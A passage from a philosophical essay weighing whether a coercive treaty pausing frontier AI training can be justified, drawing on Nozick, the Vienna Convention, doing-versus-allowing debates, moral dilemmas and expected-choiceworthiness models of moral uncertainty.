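| Protective Actions | Non-members, former members and members in breach | Non-members have not; members accepted the rule on joining |
| Amendments | All member states | Only in advance, by joining |

The export ban is a weaker case of coercion than it may appear from the table, at least towards the buyers. A company that refuses to sell someone a chip has not forced him to do anything, though the treaty does coerce the chip maker who wants to sell.

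The United States and China could together amend the treaty even if every other member objected. The other members would have agreed to this procedure when they joined, but consent requires knowing roughly what one is agreeing to, and nobody can know what the two countries will decide in ten years.

Even if every government willingly signed the treaty, the pause would still be coercive, because a government's signature is not the consent of the people it governs, and some developers would surely refuse.

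### Why limits on chips lead to limits on people

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who opposes delay, objects that any real pause would require a great deal of coercion, surveillance and social control, especially once AI is used throughout the economy. He expects the controls to be far more burdensome than those on nuclear weapons. He also doubts that building such police powers is a good way to get a free and open society.

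The draft supports him, though at first it would affect fairly few people. Hardly any individuals own 16 H100s, and Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff. But a limit on computation grows weaker as researchers find more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take only 10²² in a little over four years. Sixteen H100s could then train it in about a week, and eventually home computers could train it too.

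A government would then have to monitor everyone's computers or stop the research. Scher and colleagues favor stopping the research, because they consider monitoring home computers morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. Researchers would lose the freedom to do this work partly so that everyone else could keep some privacy.

Waiting makes a pause more coercive. Scher and colleagues designed their draft treaty for models that could not yet do much to speed up AI research. They warned that if models could, governments would have to control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones, which would be more invasive. Frontier developers have since begun to automate their research, so a pause today might need harsher controls than the treaty contains.

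Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse these powers, but they think the present course is more likely to end in tyranny. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. This is a reasonable answer to Barnett, who does not oppose all regulation and is weighing one set of downsides against another. But it doesn't address the no-coercion view, which forbids a government to coerce people now even if somebody else might otherwise coerce more people later.

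An essay in New Humanist suggests a milder standard for AI laws made in fear of catastrophe: they should have democratic consent, due process, limited scope and a way to reverse them. The draft would be hard to reverse. It has no end date, and although members would review it every three years, either the United States or China could block any change. But even a law that met all four conditions would violate the no-coercion view, because the essay counts a vote by elected representatives as consent and that view does not.

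### Developers, researchers and users

Barnett's objection concerns how much coercion a pause would require. The claim that coercion is wrong however much good it does needs a different argument, and the best-known version is in Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains it in detail.

Nozick starts from the fact that a person will often accept a burden for a greater benefit, as when she sits through a painful visit to the dentist to prevent worse pain later. She both bears the burden and gets the benefit, but when a society burdens some of its members so that others gain more, the benefit goes to different people. Someone who bears such a burden has only one life, and another person's gain does not make up for what happens to it. Nozick concludes that nobody may sacrifice her for the others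 without her consent.

Nozick calls such rules side constraints. They are agent-centred, so in his view you must not kill an innocent person even if that is the only way to stop a murderer from killing three others. By the same reasoning, a government may not coerce an innocent researcher to protect a larger number of people from rights violations.

For developers, the argument rests on property rights. On Nozick's account, owning something means having the right to choose what happens to it, within the limits set by other people's rights. A company that bought its chips honestly may therefore decide what to compute on them. Nozick applies the same idea to people and their work, and credits earlier thinkers with the view that each person has a "right to decide what would become of himself and what he would do". A researcher's inquiry is her own time and labour, so a government that forbids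 her to pursue an idea, or to tell anyone about it, makes a decision that is hers to make.

Users have a less direct complaint. Nozick's basic rights require other people to leave you alone, not to provide you with anything. A patient has no right to a drug that some future AI might discover, so a company that voluntarily stopped would not wrong him. But a government that prevents a willing company from serving a willing patient interferes with both. Under the draft, users would lose access to more capable general models, but they could keep using existing ones, and specialised research such as drug discovery could continue.

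The argument is weakest where it moves to an absolute rule. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) criticizes Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* for sliding from "to some extent" to "entirely". The fact that people lead separate lives might show that a government may not close a laboratory to make everyone else slightly richer, but it does not obviously show that the laboratory must stay open if 320 million deaths are expected as a result. Nozick left open whether rights still hold when respecting them would lead to "catastrophic moral horror", so the no-coercion view is stricter than anything he committed himself to.

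*The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State* (Warren, 2026) distinguishes absolute rights, which may be overridden only with consent, from what it calls bounded absolute rights, which have a few other exceptions, such as preventing an imminent catastrophe. Someone who holds the bounded version might permit the pause in the worked case if she thinks that a 5% risk of extinction is a catastrophe and is close enough to be imminent. The pause is certain to be forbidden only if the view has no such exception.

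Warren also shows that if rights are absolute, or even absolute within those bounds, no state is justified, because every state uses force against people who never agreed to its rule. Warren is willing to accept this conclusion, but most opponents of a pause are not. They cannot consistently object to a pause on the ground that all unconsented coercion is wrong while supporting an income tax.

### Nations that have not signed

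International law already has a consent rule for states. Under Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties 1969* (United Nations, 1980), a treaty cannot give duties or rights to a third state, meaning a country that is not a party to it, without that state's consent. Under Article 35, a third state takes on a duty only if it expressly accepts that duty in writing.

A legal commentary, *Article 34*, traces the rule to the sovereignty and independence of states. One can turn this into a moral argument that allows no exceptions. Two neighbours cannot sign a contract that obliges a third to pull down his garage, even if the street would look better without it. Similarly, if the United States and China could bind Brazil by an agreement between themselves, Brazil would be independent only for as long as they allowed it, even if the agreement was good for Brazil or for the world.

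But Article 34 only settles what a treaty can do. A non-member that trained a large model would not have broken the agreement, but other countries might still have an independent reason to stop it. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter. That article concerns self-defence against an armed attack, and training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. They argue that superintelligence could arrive so fast, and do so much damage, that countries may have to act first. Members would also promise not to regard each other's Protective Actions as aggression, but under Article 34 that promise could not bind a non-member whose data centre they had bombed.

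The legal rule cannot establish an absolute moral one either, since according to the same commentary it is "not valid in an absolute manner". Nozick's argument does not supply an absolute moral rule for nations, because it depends on the separateness of individual people, and he denied that a society is an entity with a good of its own. A nation's right to be left alone must therefore come from the rights of its people or from some further principle of independence. If it comes from its people's rights, a dictator who builds superintelligence against his subjects' wishes has little claim to it.

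### Stopping people who endanger others

Taken literally, the no-coercion view forbids the police from stopping a murderer, since he has not consented to being stopped. Hardly anybody believes this. Even Warren, who thinks no state is justified, allows people to use force against an attacker. So supporters of a pause have an obvious reply: frontier developers endanger everyone else, and a government that stops them is defending others and wrongs nobody.

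The danger from AI is uncertain, but so is the danger from most attackers. Warren argues that if a robber breaks into your home and points a gun at you, you may defend yourself even though the gun might be a toy or unloaded. He contrasts this with a group of known robbers who meet for pizza. Their meeting makes a robbery more likely, but nobody may lock them up for it, because they have not begun to attack anyone. Warren thinks no figure for the probability of harm can separate the two cases. He sympathises with the economist Murray Rothbard, who warned that "the sky is the limit" once people may use force against merely "risky" activities.

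On Warren's test, training a model looks more like the robbers eating pizza than like them drawing a gun. The developer is not attacking anyone, and any harm would come from something the system did later. But the test becomes harder to accept as the stakes rise. If the robbers' dinner had a 5% chance of killing everyone in town, few townspeople would want to wait for someone to draw a weapon before intervening.

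Developers do not intend to hurt anyone, but an example in *Action, Deontology, and Risk* (Tenenbaum 2017) suggests that this distinguishes them from attackers less than one might think. A man is driving a truck full of food to a town with a famine. The quickest way is across farmland where children often play, and he is too high up to see them. Tenenbaum thinks that the man must not cross the fields, even though the people in the town may starve, but that he must cross them during the harvest, when the farmers strictly keep the children away.

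Tenenbaum uses the case to ask what the driver may do, but it also raises the question of what others may do to stop him. If he sets off across the fields while the children are playing, it is hard to believe that a farmer who takes his keys wrongs him, even though he means no harm and has an excellent reason to hurry. During the harvest, when no children are playing there, she would have no business interfering. A developer who hopes to cure most diseases resembles the driver, and the disagreement is about whether the development endangers others, as the driver does when the children are in the field.

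In the farmland case, everyone can find out what month it is, but people who have studied AI for decades disagree about its dangers. New Humanist reports that the computer scientist Yann LeCun thinks AI is less likely than an asteroid to wipe us out. If a government may use force whenever it reasonably believes a developer is endangering people, a developer who reasonably believes he is harmless may see the government as the attacker and resist. Both would believe they were acting in self-defence, so someone needs the authority to decide between them.

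The draft gives that authority to the treaty's members, including in disputes with countries that never joined. Under its definitions, anyone who breaks the training limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. Any member with "credible evidence" may act, and a council reviews the action afterwards. At first, only the United States and China would sit on the council, and it could act only when both agreed. Either country could therefore apparently block a finding against itself if it bombed a harmless data centre.

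Finally, defence justifies force only against the people who create the danger, and the draft would restrict many others. A weather service with 20 H100s would have to admit inspectors, and a researcher who left the field years ago might have to answer questions from foreign officials. Strikes on a data centre could kill cleaners and guards. These people are like the innocent fourth person in Nozick's example, whom you may not harm to stop the murderer. In the worked case, the pause coerces 100,000 people, twenty times Scher and colleagues' estimate of the technical staff at the leading AI companies. Some of the rest may also be dangerous, but if even one is not, an absolute rule with an exception for defence still forbids the pause.

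The reply works only if the no-coercion view permits force against people who unintentionally create a serious danger, even when they dispute the evidence for it. The pause must also not coerce anyone else. A narrow order to shut down a few training runs might meet this second condition, but a worldwide treaty like the one Scher and colleagues propose almost certainly would not.

### Paying people to stop

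Nozick offered a different way to justify restricting risky behaviour, which was to compensate the people who have to stop. The idea depends on what a right amounts to. If a farmer's right to his field is a veto, a railway company must keep out unless he agrees. If it is only a claim to compensation, the company may lay its track and pay him for the damage. Legal theorists say a property rule protects the right in the first case and a liability rule in the second. Nozick's opening chapters suggest that rights are vetoes, but when he turns to risk he often treats them as claims to compensation.

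He imagines a large private agency that protects its clients, and asks what it may do about outsiders who enforce their own rights, perhaps by punishing suspects on thin evidence. The agency may stop the reckless ones without compensating them. It must leave alone any who are no more dangerous than the agency itself. It may stop those who pose a moderate risk only if it compensates them for the disadvantage this causes.

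This reasoning favours a pause on AI. Nozick thought that no payment could make up for being killed, so a right not to be killed works as a veto in practice. A company can be compensated for lost business, but after an extinction nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. If taking a 5% chance of killing everyone is reckless, a government may stop frontier developers without paying them. It could then compensate people whose activities are less dangerous but might still contribute to the risk, such as chip designers and researchers in neighbouring fields. Defence of others could not justify coercing some of these people.

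A coercive pause would have to actually pay those it restricts, and the treaty text does not require this. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues note that the American government could seize chips if it paid for them, as the Constitution requires. They also mention a programme that employed former Soviet nuclear scientists on peaceful work, but they propose no payment to non-member countries that lose access to chips.

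The right amount of compensation would be hard to settle. At the price in the draft, a cluster of 100,000 H100s costs about $3 billion, which a government could pay. But Nozick defines full compensation as whatever leaves a person no worse off than she would otherwise have been, and for a frontier developer that depends on what its next model would have done, which is the question in dispute. A company that expected the model to cure most diseases would ask for an enormous sum. A government that expected it to kill everyone, including the company's shareholders, could reply that the ban had left them better off. Nozick's principle requires compensation only for disadvantages, which may come to less than the full loss, but he never worked out how to measure a disadvantage and admitted that he was not entirely comfortable with the principle.

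Funding the pause through taxation would also take property from people who have not agreed to hand it over. Nozick's minimal state avoids taxation by charging its clients for protection and using the fees to compensate non-clients. A government that followed him strictly would have to fund the pause from voluntary contributions.

Critics have attacked the principle since the 1970s. Rabinowitz (1978), in *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, argued that Nozick's account of when people may forcibly prevent risky but unaggressive acts is "radically mistaken". The legal theorist Randy Barnett, quoted by Warren, made the most relevant objection here, that compensation cannot replace consent. A fair price makes a sale permissible because the seller accepts it. If she refuses, a buyer who takes the goods robs her even if he leaves the money.

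Nozick's compensation principle can justify a pause only to someone who sees rights as claims to compensation, but the no-coercion view treats them as vetoes. If a government sends a researcher a generous cheque, she returns it, and the government then closes her laboratory, it has forced her to stop without her consent.

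## Whether both options can be forbidden at once

A company that stops training its own models coerces nobody, so the no-coercion view allows it to stop. The no-imposed-risk view also allows this and may require it. Only someone with the power to make other people stop, such as a government, might break one prohibition or the other whatever they did.

But a government that declines to order a pause only allows the companies to expose people to the risk. Consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results, think that doing harm is no worse than allowing it. Almost all their opponents disagree, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*. The philosopher Philippa Foot held that "it makes all the difference" whether people die from a sequence of events that we start or from one that we allow to continue (quoted in Woollard, *The Doctrine of Doing and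 Allowing*, 2024).

Suppose both prohibitions cover only what people do. The company must then stop, the government must leave it alone, and both can comply at once. If the company carries on anyway, it acts wrongly, but the government breaks no prohibition by letting it. Continuing would therefore be a permitted option for the decision-maker in the worked case.

### Absolute bans on allowing

In *The Moral Theory Behind Moral Dilemmas*, Rajczi (2002) argues that the debate about moral dilemmas depends on whether there can be an absolute prohibition on allowing something to happen. The usual candidates for absolute prohibition, such as murder and torture, are acts that people perform freely. If all absolute prohibitions were like this, nobody could face a dilemma, because doing nothing would always be permissible. Someone compelled to act by an outside force would not break a prohibition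 either, because she would not be acting freely.

On this ordinary view, even letting one's own children starve is not absolutely forbidden. If a mother could feed her children only by murdering someone and taking his food, most people would say she must not do it.

One rule forbade the doctor to reveal her patient's infection, and another forbade her to leave his wife unwarned. She faced a dilemma only because the second rule forbade an omission. Similarly, a government faces a prohibition dilemma over AI only if morality absolutely forbids it to let other people impose a serious risk of death.

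Examples of moral dilemmas usually involve an absolute ban on letting a great many people die. Philosophers who deny that dilemmas exist object that it would be odd if morality absolutely forbade allowing a million deaths but not 900,000. The two cases differ only in how much is at stake, and a rule that depends on how much is at stake is not absolute. Rajczi accepts this criticism of the usual examples but points out that a ban on allowing anyone at all to die would avoid this problem.

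The ban on allowing risk can take that form, since it can protect one person as strictly as eight billion. But it still needs a risk threshold, which is also a quantity. Anyone who sees no deep difference between 900,000 deaths and a million may see none between a risk of 0.9% and one of 1.1%. The ban on imposing risk has the same problem, so this is no special reason to reject the ban on allowing risk.

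A better reason is that the ban would forbid too much. If a government must never allow a serious risk of death that it could prevent, it breaks the ban whenever it spends money on roads that could have paid for somebody's cancer treatment. Limiting the ban to risks that other people impose would help, but not enough. If a police force has ten officers and twenty people are under threat from violent partners, it must leave some of them unguarded, even though it could have guarded any one of them.

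Rajczi argues that nobody has given a good reason to rule out an absolute ban on allowing, and that people who find dilemmas impossible should trust that intuition less. He does not claim that any such ban exists, so his argument leaves the government's dilemma possible but unproven.

### Licences, subsidies and police

A ban on allowing such risks may be unnecessary if governments do more than allow them. *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?* (Sunstein and Vermeule, 2005) argues that a government never merely fails to act, because its job is to decide what people may and may not do. For example, when a court rejects a homeowner's complaint about pollution from a factory, it gives the factory a right to pollute. By the same reasoning, a government whose laws let developers train frontier models gives them a right to expose everyone to the risk.

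Lee, in *Deontology, Political Morality, and the State*, agrees that governments always act but denies that this settles the matter, because people can allow harm by acting. On Foot's account, someone who removes an obstacle to a harmful sequence already under way merely allows the harm, even though removing the obstacle is an action. By this test, a government that passed a national law overriding local bans on data centres would be acting, but it would only be allowing the risk. Not everyone accepts that doing and allowing are the only categories needed. Barry, Lindauer and Øverland, in *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*, point out that psychologists who study causal judgement distinguish enabling from causing.

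Lee also objects that Sunstein and Vermeule's argument proves too much. Congress repealed the federal speed limits in 1995, and one study attributed 12,545 deaths over the next ten years to the repeal. If governments are responsible for whatever they permit, the American government killed those people. Someone who applies a risk threshold to each person separately could accept this and still treat AI differently. In a population of around 280 million, the repeal exposed each person to a risk of about one in 22,000 over the decade, far below 5%.

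The reply is stronger when a government supports development directly. A government that pays for the data centre, or commissions a frontier model for its army, is helping to create the risk, so the ban on imposing risk may well apply. But it can end its part in the risk by withdrawing the money, which coerces no one. If the company then found other investors, the government would again merely be allowing the risk.

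Police protection is harder to withdraw. Suppose protesters chain themselves to the gates of a data centre and the police remove them. The police have then used force to clear away an obstacle to the risk. If they did not intervene, they would be allowing the protesters to coerce the company. Anyone who defends an absolute prohibition on allowing risk has to explain why allowing coercion is not absolutely forbidden too.

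Lee's own challenge to the distinction between doing and allowing rests on the duty to protect. A guard at a prison camp offers to release five children if a prisoner, Sophie, shoots another prisoner, Bruno. If the children are strangers to her, perhaps she must refuse, even though they may die in the camp. If they are her own, she violates one duty by shooting and another by refusing. Lee concludes that the distinction matters most among strangers, and a government and its citizens are not strangers.

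This shows that a government may have a very strong but not absolute duty to prevent the risk. Lee suggests that Sophie's duty to her children may outweigh her duty not to kill Bruno, but agrees that a father is not permitted to kill a man for his organs to save five of his own children. A government's duty to protect also applies mainly to its own people, and most of the eight billion people whom AI puts at risk are citizens of other countries.

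There would also be no dilemma if a prohibition stopped applying once enough lives were at stake, as Sunstein and Vermeule say most modern deontologists believe.

### Whether a sound theory can forbid everything

Suppose that morality absolutely forbids a government both to allow the risk and to coerce developers. Kant, John Stuart Mill and many others assumed that an adequate moral theory cannot produce genuine dilemmas, so they would conclude that at least one of these prohibitions is mistaken.

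Whether they are right depends partly on the kind of dilemma. Vallentyne (1992), in *Moral Dilemmas and Comparative Conceptions of Morality*, distinguishes obligation dilemmas, in which each of two incompatible actions is obligatory, from prohibition dilemmas, in which every available action is wrong. Suikkanen, in *Consequentializing Moral Dilemmas*, gives the example of David, who has forgetfully promised to call both his wife and a friend at exactly 5 p.m. David faces an obligation dilemma under a theory that requires him to make each call, and a prohibition dilemma under a theory on which it is wrong to call his wife, wrong to call his friend and wrong to call neither.

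The best-known argument against dilemmas derives a contradiction from two principles. McConnell (1978), in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics*, sets it out formally. Write O for "ought" and ◊ for "can", and let W be calling his wife and F calling his friend:

1. David ought to call his wife: O(W).
2. David ought to call his friend: O(F).
3. He cannot do both: ¬◊(W ∧ F).
4. If he ought to do each, he ought to do both: (O(W) ∧ O(F)) → O(W ∧ F). Philosophers call this principle agglomeration.
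5. If he ought to do both, he can do both: O(W ∧ F) → ◊(W ∧ F). This is an instance of "ought implies can".

Lines 1, 2 and 4 imply that David ought to make both calls, but lines 3 and 5 imply that this is false. Someone who accepts the first three lines must therefore give up one of the two principles.

A prohibition dilemma runs into the same trouble if a ban on an action means that one ought to avoid it. The government ought to avoid Continuing and ought to avoid pausing, but if these are its only options, it cannot avoid both. It can meet either demand alone by taking the other option. Agglomeration combines the two into a single demand to avoid both, which is impossible to meet. A defender of the dilemma can therefore keep "ought implies can" and reject agglomeration, as the philosopher Bernard Williams did.

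The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* describes a different argument as harder to resist, because it relies on more basic principles. If the government ought not to pause, and the only way not to pause is to continue, then it ought to continue. But it also ought not to continue, so the same action is both obligatory and forbidden. This is impossible if everything obligatory is permissible.

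In *Two types of moral dilemmas*, Vallentyne (1989) answers by separating two senses of "obligatory". An action is weakly obligatory if every alternative is wrong, and strongly obligatory if it is also permissible itself. When continuing and pausing are both wrong, each is weakly obligatory and neither is strongly obligatory. This is not a contradiction, because "the government ought to continue" then means only that pausing would be wrong. But two strong obligations cannot conflict, since each action would have to be permissible and also, as an alternative to the other, impermissible. Vallentyne therefore thinks the case against obligation dilemmas is much stronger than the case against prohibition dilemmas.

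The logic of "ought" does not rule out a prohibition dilemma over AI. Such a dilemma arises only if both bans apply without exception, pausing and continuing are the only options, and morality does not guarantee a permissible option in every situation. Most of the philosophical dispute is about the last premise.

A set of rules need not guarantee that some option is always permitted. If a club absolutely forbids its members to break promises, a member who has made two conflicting promises has no permitted option. Vallentyne considers such rules coherent. His opponent, Earl Conee, agrees about clubs but thinks morality is different, because whether a life counts as good enough depends on how it compares with the other lives the person could lead. Under utilitarianism, some option always does at least as well as the rest and so is permitted, just as somebody always passes an exam graded on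 a curve. An absolute prohibition is more like a fixed pass mark, which everyone can miss. Vallentyne concludes that only moral argument, not logic, can show which view of morality is right.

### An argument from fairness

Sayre-McCord (2013) argues in *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* that a moral theory that produces dilemmas seems unfair, because it demands the impossible of someone and then condemns her for failing. A citizen would have a legitimate complaint against a legal system under which she broke the law whatever she did. She would have the same complaint against a god whose commandments could not all be obeyed.

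For any such theory, Sayre-McCord constructs a "fairer counterpart" that keeps all the original principles but adds an exception for dilemmas. Where the original theory requires a person to do both A and B, the counterpart requires her to do A or B. If impossible demands are unfair by the original theory's standards, the counterpart is better by those same standards. Applied to AI, the counterpart would require the government either to continue or to pause, and neither choice would be wrong. The government could then choose on other grounds, such as the expected deaths.

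One objection is that a fairer set of rules may not be the true one. Lawyers can design better laws without gaining any reason to change their account of the existing law. Sayre-McCord replies that morality is different. If we devise moral principles that are better than the ones we took to be true, that is evidence that the earlier ones were wrong, because finding out what morality requires includes finding out which principles deserve our allegiance.

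The argument is weakest against the views discussed here. Sayre-McCord concedes that it fails when a theory's most basic principles entail the conflicting demands, because the exception may then remove the theory's central insight. For example, if the no-coercion view stops protecting a developer because the government also has a duty to someone else, its protection was never absolute.

The counterpart may also be unfair to the people the prohibitions protect. It frees the government from an impossible demand by weakening the claims of either developers or everyone exposed to the risk. Most of these people did nothing to create the conflict, and under a consent-based prohibition only they can give up their claims.

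In *Moral conflict and its structure*, Brink (1994) concludes, much as Sayre-McCord does, that in an insoluble conflict the only obligation is to satisfy one demand or the other. This is very natural when a swimmer can reach only one of two drowning people, but less natural when both options are things one must never do. Few people would say that a man who has to murder one of two strangers does nothing wrong so long as he murders only one.

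### Regret and what is owed afterwards

Williams argued that moral dilemmas exist by pointing to how people feel after facing one. In Aeschylus's play, Agamemnon can lead the Greek army to Troy only by sacrificing his daughter. Whichever he chose, a decent man would feel terrible about the duty he had failed, and we would think less of him if he did not. Williams took the appropriateness of this feeling as a sign that the duty still applied, which would mean that Agamemnon does wrong either way.

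McConnell objects that regret does not require wrongdoing. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Edmund Santurri, an army medic amputates a soldier's leg with too little anaesthetic. She deeply regrets the pain she caused but rightly believes that she had to operate. Remorse does involve believing that one has done wrong, but saying that Agamemnon should feel remorse whichever option he chose assumes that he faced a dilemma, which the argument was meant to prove. Fives (2024), in *Moral obligation as a conclusive reason*, likewise finds that Williams needs a further step to explain why anyone should regret not acting on a defeated reason.

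Guilt is also unreliable evidence of wrongdoing. The encyclopedia describes Bill, a careful driver who kills a boy when the boy's sled shoots under the car. Bill is not at fault, yet it would be chilling if he said he had nothing to feel guilty about and owed the parents no apology. A president who closed a laboratory and later learned that its research had been harmless might feel similar guilt, but this would not show that the closure was wrong.

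Amends can be due even without wrongdoing. Someone who breaks a minor promise to a friend in order to help an accident victim should still make it up to the friend. A government that pauses AI would therefore owe the researchers it stops an explanation, and probably money, whether or not it had any permissible alternative. Paying them afterwards would be the decent thing to do, but it would not make the coercion permissible, which Nozick hoped compensation could do.

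The two options differ in how far a government could make amends afterward. If it pauses development, it can compensate a company for a lost year, though hardly a researcher for twenty years in prison. If it lets development continue, it can make no amends if everyone dies, and even if everyone lives, it owes eight billion people an explanation for letting others gamble with their lives. The philosopher Lisa Tessman, whose work the encyclopedia discusses, calls a moral requirement non-negotiable if no benefit can make up for violating it. Survival fits this definition more clearly than the freedom to train a model does. Someone who accepts both absolute bans could use this difference to choose between the two wrongs, but the pause would still be impermissible.

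### Firms that started the race

Some philosophers accept only dilemmas that people bring on themselves. Thomas Aquinas held a view of this kind, and Alan Donagan defended one in the 20th century. A man who knowingly promises the same evening to two people will wrong one of them whatever he does, but the dilemma is his own fault, since he could have made only one of the promises.

Suppose a company helped start the race to build frontier AI while believing the race might kill everyone. It now says it cannot stop because less careful rivals would take the lead. It can stop its own work without coercing anyone, so it faces a dilemma only if it is also absolutely forbidden to allow its rivals to impose the risk. Even then, on Donagan's view, the company resembles the man with two promises. It could permissibly have stayed out of the race at the beginning, and its present difficulty does not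 excuse what it does next.

The company also helped start the sequence that it would be allowing to continue, so it is not an ordinary bystander to its rivals' work. Philosophers have trouble classifying such cases. Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh (2025), in *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, report an argument by Hanna about people who allow themselves to have done harm, as when someone poisons a well and then fails to warn the village. Promising ways to show that this is worse than merely allowing harm seem to imply that it is equivalent to doing harm, while those that deny the equivalence seem to make it mere allowing.

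Thomas Hill denies that even wrongdoers can face genuine dilemmas. He thinks morality must give everyone a way to act rightly from now on, however badly they have behaved. The company still has to decide whether to begin its next training run, and blaming it for the last one does not settle what it should do.

It is harder to say that a government made its own dilemma. A ban five years ago might have coerced fewer people, but the no-coercion view would still have forbidden it. A government that funded the race could have chosen not to, but one that only watched it begin had no earlier option that both prohibitions would have allowed. A leader who takes office after the race has started did not cause it. If only wrongdoers can face dilemmas, she must have a permissible option, so one of the two prohibitions must have an exception.

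## Giving each violation infinite disvalue

A leader who doesn't know which prohibition is correct still has to choose, whether or not genuine moral dilemmas exist. She could treat moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty. Just as a farmer who doesn't know whether it will rain weighs each possible result of planting by its probability, she can weigh each moral view's assessment of an option by her credence in that view.

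MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend a rule of this kind. They call the strength of a view's reasons for an option its choiceworthiness. Where the views supply suitable numbers, they recommend the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness, which for an option A is

EC(A) = Σᵥ c(v) × Σₒ P(o | A) × CWᵥ(o).

Here c(v) is the credence in view v, P(o | A) is the probability that A leads to outcome o, and CWᵥ(o) is the value of o according to v. The formula averages the values of the possible outcomes under each view, weighted by their probabilities, and then averages the results across views, weighted by credence.

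No finite number in this formula can represent an absolute prohibition. If coercing somebody counted as −1 billion and saving a life as +1, coercion would be justified whenever it saved more than a billion lives. A larger penalty would only raise that threshold. The infinite-disvalue model therefore assigns every violation a value of minus infinity.

Martin Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* uses headaches to illustrate a way to avoid infinity. Suppose the first person's headache counts as −1, the second person's as −½, the third's as −¼, and so on. The total never reaches −2, so a death worth −2 is worse than any number of headaches. But this scheme gives the tenth person's headache less weight than the first's only because she was counted later. The death's priority also stops being absolute once there is risk, since a 10% chance of the death counts as only −0.2, which a single headache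 can outweigh.

### Both options at minus infinity

To apply the model to the worked case, let the welfare view count −1 for each expected death and ignore delayed cures and the harm of coercion. Suppose for now that a risk violation occurs only if people actually die. The decision-maker's credences are 0.40 in the no-imposed-risk view, 0.35 in the no-coercion view and 0.25 in the welfare view, so the sums are:

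Continuing: 0.40 × 0.05 × (−∞) + 0.35 × 0 + 0.25 × (−400 million) = −∞

Coercive pause: 0.40 × 0.01 × (−∞) + 0.35 × (−∞) + 0.25 × (−80 million) = −∞

The results follow from the usual rules for infinite quantities, which *Taking Stock of Infinite Value* (Bartha, 2007) sets out. Infinity is still infinity after multiplying it by any positive number or adding any finite number to it.

Now suppose that researchers cut the extinction risk under Continuing from 5% to one in a million. Continuing would still score −∞, because 0.40 × 0.000001 × (−∞) = −∞. Only a risk of exactly zero would change the result. The welfare view has no influence either. On that view, the pause is better by 320 million expected deaths, but the result would be the same if the difference were 320 or 3 billion.

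Smith describes a doctor with the same problem. Her patient will die without treatment, and each of three medicines would cure him but might cause a fatal reaction, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001. She should obviously choose the safest one. But if a death is worth −∞, all three medicines have the same expected value. The model permits whichever option scores highest, so when they all tie, it permits all of them. It therefore implies that the leader in the worked case may do as she likes, not that she faces a prohibition dilemma.

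The number of victims also makes no difference in this model. One death already has the lowest possible value, so two deaths cannot be worse, and coercing 100,000 people is no worse than coercing one.

### Infinity minus infinity

We can't break the tie by calculating how much better one option is than the other, because that means subtracting −∞ from −∞, which is the same as ∞ − ∞ and is undefined. If ∞ − ∞ were 0, then (∞ + 1) − ∞ would be 1. But ∞ + 1 is the same as ∞, so ∞ − ∞ would have to be both 0 and 1. The same argument rules out every other finite number.

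A single option's total can also be undefined. If the decision-maker also gives a little credence to a view on which saving humanity from a 5% risk of extinction is infinitely right, the pause gets +∞ from that view and −∞ from the no-coercion view. Its total is then undefined, so it is no longer tied with Continuing.

*Surreal Decisions* (Chen and Rubio 2020) shows that infinite values can prevent us from ranking options even when the ranking is obvious. In its example, a coin toss brings an infinite benefit on heads and an infinite harm on tails. Anybody would prefer a coin with a 90% chance of heads to a fair coin, and a fair coin to one with a 90% chance of tails. But all three gambles have an expected value of ∞ − ∞, so expected value cannot rank them.

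Bartha explains a more basic difficulty, which he takes from the philosopher Edward McClennen. The usual reason for maximising expected value is a theorem. If a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms, one can assign numbers to outcomes so that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected value. Infinite values break three of the axioms, so the infinite-disvalue model relies on expected value without meeting the assumptions that support it. One axiom requires her to prefer a better chance of the same prize, and another requires her to prefer a better prize at the same odds. The third, continuity, requires that when one outcome lies between two others in value, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. Infinite disvalue breaks continuity because any chance of a violation, however small, is worse than a certain headache.

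Smith credits the point about continuity partly to Colyvan, Cox and Steele (2010), in *Modelling the moral dimension of decisions*. He does not think it settles the matter, because many people would still reject continuity and refuse to risk a severe harm for a trivial benefit, however small the risk. Colyvan and colleagues argue that standard decision theory can accommodate plausible versions of non-consequentialist theories, though it handles some variants less easily, and *What Would Lewis Do?* places them among the more optimistic writers on the question. They also ask whether a model that gets the verdicts right might still lose the reasons behind them. For example, a model might assign a very large negative value to closing a laboratory, when the person who refuses to close it does so because the researcher's life is her own to lead.

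### When a tiny credence decides

The credences in the worked case are large, but the model would work the same way if they were tiny. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that does slight harm. Doug is 99% sure of utilitarianism, which gives the lie a value of +9.99. He has a 1% credence in an absolutist view that forbids all lies, so under that view the model gives the lie a value of −∞. Multiplying −∞ by 0.01 leaves −∞, so according to the model he should let ten people die because of a rule he is almost certain is false. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism.

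*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) gives a similar example with a robot called FROBO, which can save an expected two people in one room or one person in another. It chooses the room with one person because a deontological theory dominates its calculation, even though it has very little credence in that theory and the great majority of the people it serves favour utilitarianism.

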